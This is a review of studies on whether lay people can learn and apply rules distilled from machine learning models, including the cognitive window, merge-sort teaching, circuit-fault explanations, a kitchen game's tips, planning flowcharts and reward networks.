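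These results suggest that people can learn to use a visual feature that nobody can describe, provided they see enough labelled examples. But Soto and Ashby analysed only participants who reached a minimum accuracy during training, so the beginners' good results on new faces come only from those who learned the category. In the first experiment, this criterion excluded ten of the 36 beginners and one of the 19 people with earlier practice.

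### Working memory and what lay people already know

To discover a rule, people have to keep a possible rule in mind, compare it with the feedback and replace it if it fails. This uses working memory, the ability to hold and handle information for a short time. In studies that Soto and Ashby review, a second task that occupied working memory harmed learning of rule-based categories more than learning of information-integration categories. However, studies of individual differences have not linked working-memory capacity to performance on one particular kind of category.

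People who are told a rule don't have to work it out, but they still have to remember each condition and keep track of which ones they have checked. Distraction probably interferes more with following a long checklist than with recognizing a single feature that people have learned to see at a glance. This is an inference, because the memory studies tested how people learn categories, not how they follow a checklist.

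Experiments with shapes are designed to exclude prior knowledge. Nosofsky and colleagues decided at random whether shape, size or line pattern would matter for each student, so expectations about squares could not help. Lay learners bring many expectations to real tasks. In Soto and Ashby's experiments, students who sorted faces by gender or emotion alone had stopped improving by the third block. Students who had to combine gender and emotion improved slowly and transferred their learning poorly. Soto and Ashby suggest that familiar dimensions can hinder learning when a category combines them, because people keep using those dimensions instead of forming a new one that suits the task.

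An extracted rule may therefore be harder to learn if it combines familiar features in an unfamiliar way than if it relies on distinctions lay people already make or on a feature that is entirely new to them. Prior beliefs about cause and effect may also matter. A reader who sees no reason why the word "Chicago" would indicate a fake hotel review may forget that clue or refuse to use it. Domain experts have many more such beliefs, which may help or hinder them.

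### Which extracted rules should be learnable

An extracted rule should be learnable if it has few conditions and each condition concerns something that people can see and name. The rule for sexing chicks is an ideal case because, like Type I, it depends on one feature, whether the bead is round. A rule with few conditions can still be hard to learn if people can't judge the features it uses. For example, "If features 1 and 5 are present and feature 2 is absent, choose class 1" is short by Feldman's measure, but nobody can check feature 5 by looking if it is the activity of a unit inside a network. If feature 5 is a blend of brightness and saturation, people may see it without being able to judge it separately.

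Wording also affects how hard a rule is to learn. Feldman's labelling effect suggests describing the smaller category and assigning everything else to the other. "At least two of these three signs" is also easier to remember than a list of every qualifying combination.

Rules that add up many weak cues should be the hardest. Type IV is a small example. An object gets one point each for being square, black or small, and belongs to category A if it has at least two points. A model that adds up weighted cues can represent Type IV exactly, but it can't represent Type II. In Type II, changing the colour from black to white moves a square out of category A and a triangle into it, so no single weight for colour can be right. Yet students in the 1994 experiment made about twice as many errors on Type IV as on Type II. So a pattern that is simple for such a model may be hard for people, and vice versa.

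The problem grows with the number of cues. If a category requires at least six of ten cues, any of 210 different sets of six is enough. People can count the cues instead of learning the sets, but only if every cue has the same weight. The word weights in Lai and colleagues' hotel-review model differ, so a reader would have to add up dozens of unequal numbers.

### A better rule can give worse decisions

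Designers of a teachable rule have to choose between making it more accurate and making it easier to apply. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the rule gives the right one with probability *a*, which is its validity. A person applies the rule correctly with probability *q*, and otherwise gives the opposite answer. The person is right if the rule is right and they apply it correctly, or if the rule is wrong and they misapply it. If the two kinds of error are independent, then:

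P(person is right) = *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

| Rule | Rule is right (*a*) | Person applies it correctly (*q*) | Person is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 78% | 95% | 75.2% |
| Longer | 86% | 75% | 68.0% |
| Perfect, but as hard to apply as the longer rule | 100% | 75% | 75.0% |

The longer rule is eight points more valid than the short one, but people who use it are about seven points less accurate. If people misapplied a rule a quarter of the time, they would be slightly less accurate than people using the short rule, even if the rule itself were never wrong. Learners who were already right 70% of the time would become more accurate with the short rule but less accurate with the longer one. Ai and colleagues' "cognitive window" is a related limit on how complicated an explanation can be and still be useful, though it concerns rules written as logic or plain text.

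Rearranging the formula shows how the two probabilities combine:

P(person is right) − ½ = 2(*a* − ½)(*q* − ½)

The comparison depends on the product of the two probabilities' distances above chance. The short rule gives 2 × 0.28 × 0.45 = 0.252. People would have to apply the longer rule correctly at least 85% of the time to match this, because 2 × 0.36 × 0.35 is also 0.252.

The same equation gives a rough estimate for the hotel reviews. The model was right 86.3% of the time, and the people in question reached about 60% after the tutorials. If they were trying to reproduce the model's answers, they succeeded in only about 64% of cases. That assumption fits the task loosely, because the tutorials never gave them the whole model.

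The formula makes the strong assumption that people are equally likely to depart from the rule whether it is right or wrong. If they depart from it mainly where it is right, their accuracy could fall as low as 73% with the short rule and 61% with the longer one. If they depart from it mainly where it is wrong, because they notice that something doesn't fit, their accuracy could reach 83% with the short rule and 89% with the longer one, which reverses the ranking. Lay learners have little basis for noticing such cases, so the formula is probably a better guide for them than for experts. Researchers can test the assumption by recording whether each answer follows the rule as well as whether it is correct.

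### How much of a model's knowledge fits into a short rule

One view is that researchers can compress much of what a model has learned into parts that people can learn. Chick sexing supports this view, since a page of instructions replaced much of what had seemed to need years of practice. Feldman's results suggest that people are good at learning whatever has a short description. Fass and Feldman (2002) found in *Categorization Under Complexity* that description length also accounted well for how people learned a wide range of regular and irregular categories in two dimensions. If people and models both use regularities in the world, a good description of those regularities might be useful to both.

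The opposing view is that part of a model's advantage comes from many small cues that no short rule captures. In *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) called Feldman's result important but limited to a restricted domain, and asked how far it extends to other concepts. Soto and Ashby point out that people can't recognize most everyday objects by a few separate features and have to combine many that interact. They say that reading X-rays and identifying birds require learning categories of this kind.

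Either view can be right, depending on how the useful information is spread across the cues. Suppose two categories are equally common and each cue points to the correct one 60% of the time, independently of the others. A model that follows the majority of 25 cues is right about 85% of the time. A person who learns three of the cues and follows their majority is right 65% of the time, and one who does the same with nine is right 73%. Choosing the cues more carefully would not help, because they are all equally accurate.

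Now suppose one cue is right 80% of the time and three others are each right 60% of the time. The strong cue gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of its answer. If all three weak cues point to the other answer, their combined odds are 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1, which is too low to change the decision. A rule that uses only the strong cue is therefore as accurate as the best possible rule using all four.

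Counting cues can also make a category look harder than it is. Soto and Ashby's morphed faces differed in many small details of shape, but people seem to have learned to see these details as a single dimension, possibly because the details always changed together. Words in hotel reviews don't vary together in this way, and a reader is less likely to be able to learn to see hundreds of them as one feature.

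Researchers can measure how much of a model's useful knowledge a short rule loses by comparing the rule's validity with the model's accuracy on new cases. If the gap is large, better teaching of the same rule can't close it.

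## Teaching rules written as logic or plain text

Some machine learning systems produce models that are already sets of short rules, so nothing is lost in compressing them for people to learn. Stephen Muggleton at Imperial College London, Ute Schmid at the University of Bamberg and their colleagues have used such systems in a series of trials with people. The later trials use puzzles with known answers, which the learned rules solve correctly. If a rule doesn't help people in these trials, the cause must be its wording, how people learn and apply it, or a task that leaves no room for the rule to improve their performance.

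### Three grades of machine learning

The researchers aim for the highest of three grades of learning system that Michie defined. A *weak* system improves with data but doesn't explain what it has learned. A *strong* system also writes out what it has learned in symbols that people can interpret. An *ultra-strong* system also teaches people more than they would learn from the examples alone. A system that prints a correct rule with 400 conditions is strong, but it is ultra-strong only if people do better after studying the rule.

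Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) point out in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* that Michie judged learning systems on both accuracy and comprehensibility. Definitions from the 1990s tended to mention only accuracy because comprehensibility was harder to measure. Muggleton's group proposed measuring comprehensibility by people's scores on new cases, which led to the learning-gain formula E_ex.

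Their rules come from *inductive logic programming* (ILP). Researchers give an ILP system examples, counterexamples and background ideas, and the system searches for rules that cover every example and no counterexample. One system learned that a player of noughts and crosses can win in two moves if the first leaves her with two pairs and her opponent with none. A "pair" is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. The rule works because the opponent can block only one pair and has none of his own to complete.

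The researchers had supplied the idea of a pair. An earlier system without it learned a different rule for the same positions: choose a move after which the opponent can't win immediately and every reply leaves you a winning move. This rule is also correct, but a player using it must imagine each reply, whereas with the first rule she only has to count pairs.

The 2018 trial used a *relational* concept, one defined by how things are linked, such as "grandparent", rather than by the features of a single thing. Participants could not work out the concept from examples, but they applied it correctly once they had the ILP system's definition. Ai and colleagues describe this as the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. Shepard's Type VI categories are similarly hard to discover but easy to apply once somebody states the rule. However, the 2018 task was simple classification, while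 in the later trials people choose moves or carry out procedures.

### When an explanation does harm

The Island Game trial used a disguised version of noughts and crosses to find out when explanations help and when they hurt. Ai and colleagues proposed that a useful explanation must fall within a "cognitive window", meaning that it is short enough for people to learn and takes less mental work to apply than solving the problem without it.

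For the first limit, they treat learning as a search through possible rules. Suppose a learner can build each line of a rule from *m* templates. Each template has one conclusion and up to *j* conditions, and any of *p* ideas can fill each slot. One line can then take *m* × *p*^(1 + *j*) forms. If people can take in at most *n* lines, the largest set of rules they can search is:

*B* = (*m* × *p*^(1 + *j*))^*n*

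The noughts-and-crosses system had four templates, two relevant ideas (making a move and counting pairs) and at most two conditions per line, so a line could take 4 × 2³ = 32 forms. That allows 1,024 rules with two lines, about a million with four and about 34 billion with seven.

For the second limit, Ai and colleagues count the symbols in every statement that a person has to work through. A noughts-and-crosses board costs 10 symbols, one for each square and one for the board itself, and working out a single move costs 34. They compare the total for the learned rule with the total for a solution that uses as few background ideas as possible, which stands for solving the problem unaided. If *S* is the set of possible rules of the same size as the one in the explanation, the window consists of two conjectures:

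1. E_ex < 0 if |*S*| > *B*
2. E_ex ≤ 0 if cost(learned rule, *x*) ≥ cost(unaided solution, *x*) for every new problem *x*

The two conjectures are that a rule that is too long makes people perform worse, and that a rule that saves no work doesn't make them perform better. Both describe only when an explanation will fail, so a rule that satisfies both limits could still be useless. Counting symbols is also a crude measure of effort because, like using formula length to measure difficulty, it treats every symbol as equally hard to handle.

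The Island Game had three kinds of problem, some within these limits and some outside them. Ai and colleagues analysed results from the 58 of 90 online workers who had middling pre-test scores, 29 in each group.

| Problem | What the explanation teaches | Expected effect | Taught group compared with examples-only control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete a line | No benefit, because the rule saves no work | No significant difference |
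| Win in two moves | Make two pairs and leave the opponent none | Benefit possible | Better (*p* = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Make one pair, let the opponent block it, then make two pairs | Harm, because the rule is too long | Level before training, but its scores fell afterwards (*p* = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues think the three-move explanation did harm because people learned only part of it. A player who remembers to make a pair, but not what to do after the opponent blocks it, may choose a pair that does not lead to a win.

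The pattern fits the window, but the test is lenient. With 29 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small benefit on one-move problems. The researchers also estimated *n* from the same experiment, using some participants' written descriptions of their strategies, so they did not predict in advance how long a rule has to be before it does harm. They concluded that online workers could take in two lines and students four, whereas the three-move strategy has seven lines. People may also be able to follow a rule that they can't describe well in writing.

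The descriptions were mostly poor. On two-move problems, only 2 of 37 answers from taught online workers and 1 of 33 from the control group met the researchers' standard for high quality. No one in any group gave a high-quality description of the three-move strategy. These figures probably understate what people knew, because the researchers preferred to ask about moves that participants got wrong or hesitated over.

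### Teaching a procedure in stages

A teacher can divide a rule that is too long to learn at once into parts. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* tests this idea with merge sort, which here orders items by weight by merging short sorted rows into longer ones. To merge two rows, you compare the first item in each, move the lighter one to the new row and repeat. When one row runs out, you add the rest of the other. An ILP system that already had a rule for merging needed three more lines to define sorting, while a system without it needed five. People who learn merging first should likewise have fewer possible rules to search when they reach sorting.

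Participants arranged pictures of fruit by weight, using an on-screen balance that compared two at a time. The fruit concealed the numbers, so participants couldn't read off the order. Of the four groups (20, 20, 20 and 19 people), two learned merging before sorting and two learned sorting first. Within each pair, one group saw explanations of merging and the other saw only the correct and incorrect results. The score was the rank correlation between the participant's order and the correct order, with a reduced score for reversed orders. A perfect answer scores 1, and the order 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5 scores 0.66.

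People who learned merging first sorted better (*p* = 0.001). Explanations made no significant difference to either merging or sorting, and they did not increase the advantage of learning merging first. The researchers had expected explanations not to help with merging, because the learned rule already used as few ideas as possible and so saved no work. As with one-move wins, the lack of a significant difference is consistent with the window, but a modest effect would also go undetected in groups of 20.

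Forgetting could explain some of the advantage of learning merging first. Everyone took the sorting test last, so people who trained on sorting first did merging exercises between their sorting training and the test. The researchers acknowledge that they could not completely rule out such effects.

The researchers also compared the order in which people weighed the fruit with 24 versions of known sorting algorithms. One of these was quicksort, which picks one item and divides the rest into lighter and heavier. Of the 20 people who learned merging first with explanations, 7 used something like quicksort at least once in training, and 13 did in the test. The group's quicksort-like answers averaged 0.83, compared with 0.73 for its other answers. The researchers interpret this as evidence that explanations and a good teaching order together help people adopt efficient strategies.

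But training had four sorting problems and the test had eight, so people had twice as many chances to use any given method. Someone who used a quicksort-like method on one problem in eight, on average, would have a 41% chance of using it at least once in training and a 66% chance in the test, even without learning anything in between. In the group that learned sorting first and saw no explanations, answers resembling insertion sort, a simpler method, averaged 0.88. The comparison of strategies therefore adds little evidence that the explanations helped, and they did not raise overall scores.

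### Learning to choose the most informative test

In the Island Game and sorting trials, experts had to write new templates for each task to turn the learned rules into English. In their 2025 trial, Ai and colleagues asked whether language models could write the explanations instead, and whether people could learn a strategy in one setting and use it in others.

Participants trained on a faulty electrical circuit. Batteries send current through a network of gates to a lightbulb, and a gate passes current on only if all its incoming cables carry it. One gate is broken, so the bulb is off. A participant can connect extra power at a labelled test point. The fault lies before that point if the bulb comes on, and elsewhere if it stays off. The task is to choose the first test.

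A good first test splits the gates that might be faulty as evenly as possible. The ILP system learned this strategy in five steps, each from a single circuit. It learned to recognise gates whose current reaches the bulb only through a given point, separate them from the other gates, count each group, compare the counts for different tests and pick the best test. In plain language, the final rule is to choose the test whose smaller group is as large as possible.

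The score measures how much a test is expected to reveal. If all suspects are equally likely to be faulty and a share *q* of them falls into one group, the expected information in bits is:

information = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

With eight suspects, the possible splits give these values:

| Split | Expected information | Suspects left, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1 bit | 4 |
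| 3 and 5 | 0.95 bits | 4.25 |
| 2 and 6 | 0.81 bits | 5 |
| 1 and 7 | 0.54 bits | 6.25 |
| 0 and 8 | 0 bits | 8 |

A 1/7 split identifies the faulty gate one time in eight and otherwise leaves seven suspects. Some circuits have no test that splits the suspects evenly, so Ai and colleagues rescaled each problem to give the best available test a score of 1. If the best split is 3/5, for example, a 1/7 split scores 0.54/0.95, or 0.57. Someone who always chose the most lopsided informative test would still earn more than half of the available credit.

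The researchers recruited 150 people online and excluded six who averaged more than two minutes per problem. Of the remaining 144, 40 learned without explanations, 62 read machine-written explanations and 42 read short ones written by experts. Everyone trained on circuits in three phases and saw the right answers. They first identified the gates and batteries that fed only one of two bulbs. Then they worked out which gates a test would clear, and finally they compared two ways of searching the same circuit.

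The test had 15 problems, five of each type. In the water problems, participants looked for a blockage by choosing where to measure pressure. In the list problems, they looked for a number in an ordered list, where the best strategy is to check the middle first. The same halving strategy works well for all three types, so someone who had learned it as a general idea should do well on all 15 problems.

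The planned analyses found no significant difference between the three groups on circuits (*p* = 0.32), water (*p* = 0.85) or lists (*p* = 0.41). These are the trial's most trustworthy results because Ai and colleagues registered the tests in advance, but they don't rule out a modest benefit. A standard test comparing groups of 40 and 62 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.57 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

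### Who benefited from the short explanations

Ai and colleagues then ran subgroup analyses, which they call exploratory. They divided participants by their score on the first problem into a stronger group of 56 and a weaker group of 88. On circuits, stronger participants who had read the expert-written explanations scored 1.08 standard deviations above those who had learned alone (*p* = 0.046) and 0.97 above those who had read machine-written explanations (*p* = 0.038). The machine-written explanations gave stronger participants no significant advantage over learning alone (*p* = 0.75).

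For the other two tasks, the researchers had to divide participants further to find an advantage.

| Task | Participants in whom expert-written explanations seemed to help | Advantage over learning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Stronger | 1.08 SD (*p* = 0.046) |
| Lists | Stronger, and spent longer reading | 1.35 SD (*p* = 0.046) |
| Water, difficult problems only | Stronger, and read quickly | 1.26 SD (*p* = 0.052) |

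It is hard to see why slow readers should benefit on lists and quick readers on water pipes. When researchers try several ways of splitting a sample, some will produce an apparent effect by chance, and estimates of those effects will tend to be too large. The 56 stronger participants were also spread across all three groups, so each comparison involved few people.

Another weakness is that the researchers identified stronger participants by their scores on the first test problem. Participants solved it after training, so an explanation might already have affected their scores. The groups did not differ significantly in how many people counted as stronger, but a pre-test would have avoided the problem. The evidence for task transfer is therefore weak.

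### Why high ratings did not predict learning

To produce the machine-written explanations, two language models that specialise in code each described the learned programs in plain English, and a third model combined the descriptions. Three models then graded the results from 1 to 10. Ai and colleagues read the top quarter and chose one explanation for each training phase, prioritising correctness.

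Human checking was necessary because the graders gave scores of 8, 6 and 9 to an explanation with a basic error. The explanation told learners to count the gates before and after a test point along one path, which doesn't work in general for circuits with branches.

The graders' instructions help explain why they preferred texts that did not teach. They had to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. None of these criteria covers whether a reader could remember the explanation a few minutes later. The expert-written explanation for the last training phase is 38 words long. Its advice is to compare the two groups for each test and choose the test whose smaller group is largest. The machine-written explanation contains the same advice but is about 300 words long. It introduces four invented tools, including a "Circuit Divider" and a "Group Size Calculator",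 and repeats several times that a balanced split is best.

Ai and colleagues attribute the difference in learning to this extra complexity and relate it to the cognitive window. But their formal definition of the window can't explain the difference. Both of the window's limits depend on the learned program, and the long and short explanations describe the same programs, so either both explanations fall inside the window or both fall outside it. To cover this case, the definition would also have to include a measure of the text that people read.

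Another possible reason is that the machine-written explanation for the second phase was misleading. It sorts gates by whether they get power only from the tested point, and says that those with other sources may be faulty whatever the test result. According to the trial's instructions, however, all the gates before the test point work if the bulb stays off. Ai and colleagues judged that the explanation described the strategy correctly, but a careful reader could have struggled to reconcile it with the instructions.

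The evidence for a gap between ratings and learning is also indirect. The graders preferred the machine-written explanations to ones that a single model had written without help from the coding models. They also preferred new machine-written explanations of the Island Game and merging to the older templates. But people never studied those new explanations, and the graders used the expert-written circuit explanations as reference answers instead of scoring them. The trial shows that highly rated explanations can fail to teach, but to measure how closely ratings follow learning, researchers would have to teach people with explanations that received high, middling and low ratings.

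The trial also cannot separate the effect of who wrote an explanation from the effect of its length. The models might have done better if the researchers had asked them for three sentences, and a fourth group with short machine-written explanations would have tested this. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may write better explanations.

### Guidance drawn from expert tutors

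Longer machine-written guidance was more successful in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, a paper on maths tutoring. The language model GPT-4o read 320 conversations between tutors and children in the first five years of school. Each conversation ended with a child's mistake and was followed by two replies to it, one from a novice tutor and one from an expert. The model then wrote the steps that experts seemed to follow.

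The researchers tested this guidance on 456 people recruited online who had never tutored maths. All participants saw three conversations with expert replies and then wrote replies to five other mistakes. One group, the examples-only control, had no guidance. Another received a three-step account that earlier researchers developed from interviews with four expert tutors. This account did not depend on GPT-4o's work, so the study can compare a machine's rule with a human one in a way the circuit trial could not.

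GPT-4o also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. The table gives the average difference between an expert's reply and a novice's reply to the same mistake.

| Guidance for novices | Experts' lead |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without seeing conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from conversations, limited to three | 0.46 |
| Experts' own three-step account | 0.43 |
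| GPT-4o's steps from conversations, with no limit | −0.09 |

Novices with the last kind of guidance scored about as well as experts, and significantly closer to them than any other group. The guidance helped despite having eight steps, which may have been easier to carry out than those in the circuit trial. For example, one step tells tutors to acknowledge the child's effort, which a novice can do by starting with "Good try". About 60% of this group's replies began with such a phrase, compared with about 40% in the group whose guidance GPT-4o had written without seeing conversations.

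The advantage over the experts' own account came from scores for caring, which were 0.82 points higher. Scores for usefulness did not differ significantly. The guidance therefore seems to have taught novices to sound more encouraging without clearly improving how they helped a child correct the mistake.

GPT-4o both wrote the guidance and scored the replies, so it might have favoured replies that followed its own advice. A second model, Grok, gave a similar pattern of scores. Eight experienced tutors also rated a sample of mostly machine-written replies, and their ranking agreed well with GPT-4o's on caring (correlation 0.79) but less well on usefulness (0.54). The study did not test whether children learned more maths from the replies.

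## Teaching lay people strategies found by reinforcement learning

The puzzle-solving systems produce rules that people can translate into English. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error in pursuit of a reward, usually produces a *policy* instead, which assigns an action, or a probability for each possible action, to every state the program might encounter. Even in a small game about running a kitchen, a state records which jobs are finished, who is doing what and how long each worker still needs. There are too many states to list, and a neural network that computes the policy contains nothing a person could memorise. Researchers therefore have to reduce the policy to something people can learn. They have tried a single tip, a flowchart or a few lines of instructions, and demonstrations of the policy in action.

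### One tip for a busy kitchen

For *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri built a game in which the player manages a virtual kitchen and has to serve four burgers in as few time steps as possible. Each burger needs chopping, cooking and plating, in that order. The three workers differ in speed, which players discover only by giving them jobs. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2021), the chef cooks a burger in 4 steps, the sous-chef in 8 and the server in 12, but the server plates one in 1 step and the chef in 6. The best possible result is 20 steps with all three workers and 34 if the chef is away.

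To find a tip, the researchers first recorded 355 people playing without advice, and trained a neural network to play well. They then estimated *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and playing well from then on. Every time step costs one point, so *Q* is minus the number of steps still needed. For each candidate tip, the algorithm goes through the recorded games and changes the player's action wherever the tip applies:

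predicted gain = average over games of Σ [*Q*(*s*, action under the tip) − *Q*(*s*, action the player took)]

Suppose good play would need 12 more steps after the player's choice but only 9 after the choice the tip recommends. The tip then gets 3 points for that position. The algorithm selects the tip with the highest total, so it favours tips that correct mistakes that waste many steps over tips that correct mistakes that are merely common. Adding up the points this way assumes that players always follow the tip and still reach the same positions as before, which can't be quite true, because a new habit leads to new positions.

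Each of the algorithm's original rules covered one worker doing one job on one burger. Players found these rules too complicated, so the researchers merged them into statements such as "Server should cook twice". In pilot studies, players could not follow combinations of tips even when those combinations were part of the best strategy, which fits the idea of a cognitive window.

The main experiment randomly assigned new players to four groups. The first got no tip, and the second got the algorithm's tip. The third got the tip that earlier players most often chose from a list as the best advice for newcomers. The fourth got a tip from a simpler algorithm, which copied frequent actions of the best strategy regardless of how much they mattered. With a full kitchen, 1,317 people played three rounds. Another 1,011 played two rounds with the chef and four without. The table shows the average number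 of steps in the last round, as reported in Bastani and colleagues' online appendix.

| Source of tip | Tip for the full kitchen | Steps | Tip without the chef | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 23.9 | | 37.8 |
| Algorithm | Chef should never plate | 23.0 | Server should cook twice | 37.1 |
| Earlier players | Strategically leave some workers idle | 24.1 | Server should cook once | 37.6 |
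| Copying frequent actions | Chef should chop once | 24.0 | Sous-chef should plate twice | 38.4 |

The algorithm's tip significantly outperformed all the alternatives in both kitchens. (The article's text gives the average with this tip in the full kitchen as 22.5, which would make the advantage larger.) But the gains were less than half of what the algorithm had predicted for the average player who adopted the tip. The predicted savings were 2.1 steps in the full kitchen and 1.8 without the chef, and the actual savings compared with no tip were 0.9 and 0.7.

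The average also conceals an uneven benefit, since the tip seems to have helped a minority of players a great deal and most hardly at all. Without the chef, 19% of players with the algorithm's tip finished the last round in the best possible 34 steps, compared with less than 1% in every other group. The rest of that group averaged about 37.9 steps, almost exactly the same as people without a tip. The players who reached 34 were probably better than average to begin with, so some of the others may have gained a little.

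Dropout may explain some of the differences between the groups, since a confusing tip could have led weaker players to quit. Of the 1,965 people who started the version with the missing chef, only 1,011 finished and met the researchers' criteria, which excluded anyone who failed an attention check or took more than 45 steps over a round. The researchers ran all the groups at the same time, so changes in who signed up can't explain the differences.

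### Advice that looks wrong

The tip "Server should cook twice" makes sense when the chef is absent, because cooking then holds everything up and a sous-chef who cooks three burgers has too little time for other jobs. But it looks like bad advice, since the server is the slowest cook and players had just spent two rounds learning to keep her away from the grill. Few players followed the tip at first. The share who did more than doubled over the four rounds, but it stayed below the share who followed the earlier players' advice to have the server cook once. One player wrote afterwards, "I did not listen to it at first", and added that the tip had turned out to help.

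Popular advice was easier to follow because it asked for less change. Players who received no tip had the server cook once about as often as players who were advised to. The earlier players had correctly noticed that the server must cook more when the chef is away, but they underestimated how much more. Limiting the vote to the best earlier players would not have helped, because it would have produced the same tip.

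The tip about the sous-chef is correct, since plating twice is part of the best strategy, but people who had this tip finished half a step later than people who had none. Bastani and colleagues think this is because plating comes late in the game, after the cooking decisions that determine the result. A tip can therefore accurately describe part of a good policy and still do harm when people combine it with their own habits. The harmful explanation in the Island Game may have failed for a similar reason.

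Players given the algorithm's tip also used parts of the best strategy that the tip didn't mention. They were more likely than players without a tip to have the sous-chef plate twice and the server chop once. The researchers interpret this as learning beyond the tip, but some of it may follow automatically from obeying the tip. A server who spends 24 steps cooking has little time to chop, so a player who obeys the tip will probably give most of the chopping to the sous-chef without understanding why.

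A follow-up experiment with 1,496 people tested whether players would perform better if they followed the algorithm's tip more often. For the first two rounds without the chef, some players were paid to follow the tip, some read that high-performing players followed it, and some got both incentives. In the last round, after the incentives had ended, the three groups followed the tip more often by 18%, 8% and 13% respectively. Payment alone reduced the number of steps by 0.4 (*p* = 0.03), the combination reduced it by 0.01, and the message about other players had no significant effect. So people can follow a tip without adjusting the rest of their plan to it.

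The tip stayed on the screen during play, so these experiments measure performance with help. Most people could surely have remembered its four words, but a final round without the tip would have shown whether they still used it. Players also worked in the same kitchen repeatedly, so there were no held-out items. The results show that a well-chosen tip speeds up practice on one problem, but not whether players could apply its logic to a kitchen with other workers or another menu.

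### Flowcharts for planning

In *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies*, Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2020) turned policies for planning into flowcharts, which can describe a whole procedure, whereas a tip covers one decision. Their participants chose between six routes, each with three stops. Every stop had a hidden number of points, which a participant could pay a small fee to reveal. Participants had to find a good route without spending too much on information. The policy therefore covers what to look at next and when to stop looking, and the participant then chooses a route based on what they have found.

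The researchers use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for this search, taking the cost of looking into account. They then give a program called AI-Interpret a list of simple features, such as whether a stop is the last on its route or lies on the best route found so far. AI-Interpret searches for a logical formula over these features that imitates the policy's recorded choices. The formula becomes a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. A person thinks of a stop to reveal, then answers the questions to check whether the strategy permits it.

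In one experiment, about 58% of participants with a flowchart made more than half of their clicks in line with the strategy, compared with 10% of participants without one. The median expected score from participants' clicks rose from 4.0 to 6.2 points, or from 43% to 67% of the best strategy's score. People understood enough of the flowchart to plan better, although only a quarter of them followed the strategy in more than 80% of their clicks.

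Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, suspected that the flowchart format was part of the problem. People can use this kind of flowchart to check their own ideas, but not to find out what to do first. The researchers rewrote the same strategy as two steps and compared the versions in an experiment with 42 people. They replaced the features with coloured marks so that nobody had to judge whether a stop lay on the best route. Participants didn't know that the numbers were points, and they only had to click as the description required.

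People given the two steps made 85% of their clicks correctly and took 21 seconds per trial, compared with 69% and 32 seconds for people given the flowchart. The scores their clicks would have earned did not differ significantly. The evidence is modest, with only 21 people in each group, but it separates the difficulty of recognising a rule's features from the difficulty of following its layout, which most teaching experiments mix. People with the flowchart got almost a third of their clicks wrong even though the features were as plain as a coloured dot, so the layout of a rule can make it hard to apply even when its features are easy to see.

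### The same strategy for hotels and mortgages

Becker and colleagues then wrote an algorithm that converts AI-Interpret's formulas into instructions of the form "do this until that happens". They applied it to a version of the route task in which the points at the last stop vary most. The best strategy for this version is to look at the last stops first and quit looking after finding the highest possible value. A small dictionary translates the instructions into the terms of a particular task. Participants in a road-trip task read that they should look up the most distant hotels first and stop if they found the lowest possible price. Participants in a mortgage task read the same advice about the interest rates furthest in the future.

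In the road trip task, participants had to end their trip in a city with an airport. Hotels in these cities were mostly expensive, but one cost only $20, and looking up each price cost $10. In the mortgage task, participants could reveal up to three interest rates for free before choosing one of three mortgages. The researchers analysed data from 109 people, who did eight trials of each task with or without the instructions.

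| | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Early look-ups that concerned the final stage, road trip | 35% | 64% |
| Early look-ups that concerned the final stage, mortgage | 51% | 83% |
| Average road-trip score | 237 | 276 |
| Trials in which people chose the cheapest mortgage | 47% | 81% |

All four differences are statistically significant, and the improvement with mortgages is large. But three free look-ups were exactly enough to reveal the long-term rate of every mortgage, and the mortgage whose rates fell over time was always the cheapest. A person could therefore choose well by following the instructions and comparing three numbers, without understanding why the long-term rates mattered more.

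The instructions stayed at the top of the screen, so the experiment did not measure what people had learned. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish people who gained insight into the strategy from people who merely complied. The success with hotels and mortgages is also not an example of task transfer, because the researchers, not the participants, recognised that the two tasks had the same structure and rewrote the advice for each one.

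Becker and colleagues cite earlier work by Callaway and colleagues as evidence that people can carry such a strategy to another task. Callaway and colleagues trained people on the route task with an automatic tutor, which praised clicks that matched the best strategy and made people wait after poor ones, with longer waits for worse clicks. Trained people also planned better in an environment they had not practised in. Becker and colleagues chose on-screen aids partly because training on simple tasks rarely transfers to the more complicated problems of everyday life.

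### A strategy handed down through five generations

The third way to convey a policy is to let people watch it in use. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether people can learn a machine's strategy by imitation and pass it on after the machine is no longer present.

The 1,155 online participants played on "reward networks" of 12 points joined by 30 one-way links. Each link had a reward between −50 and 400, and a player made ten moves, seeing only the links that led out of points they had visited. Most people take the best reward on offer, which can earn at most 10 × 200 = 2,000. A player could earn more with the counterintuitive strategy of choosing losses at the start. After at least three losses, the player reached a region where each move could earn 400, so the highest possible total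 was 3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650.

A small neural network learned this strategy in about five minutes of training. Like human players, it was shown only the next links, and it first learned to take the best immediate reward. It had 20,000 practice games to find a better strategy, whereas people in the first generation had six.

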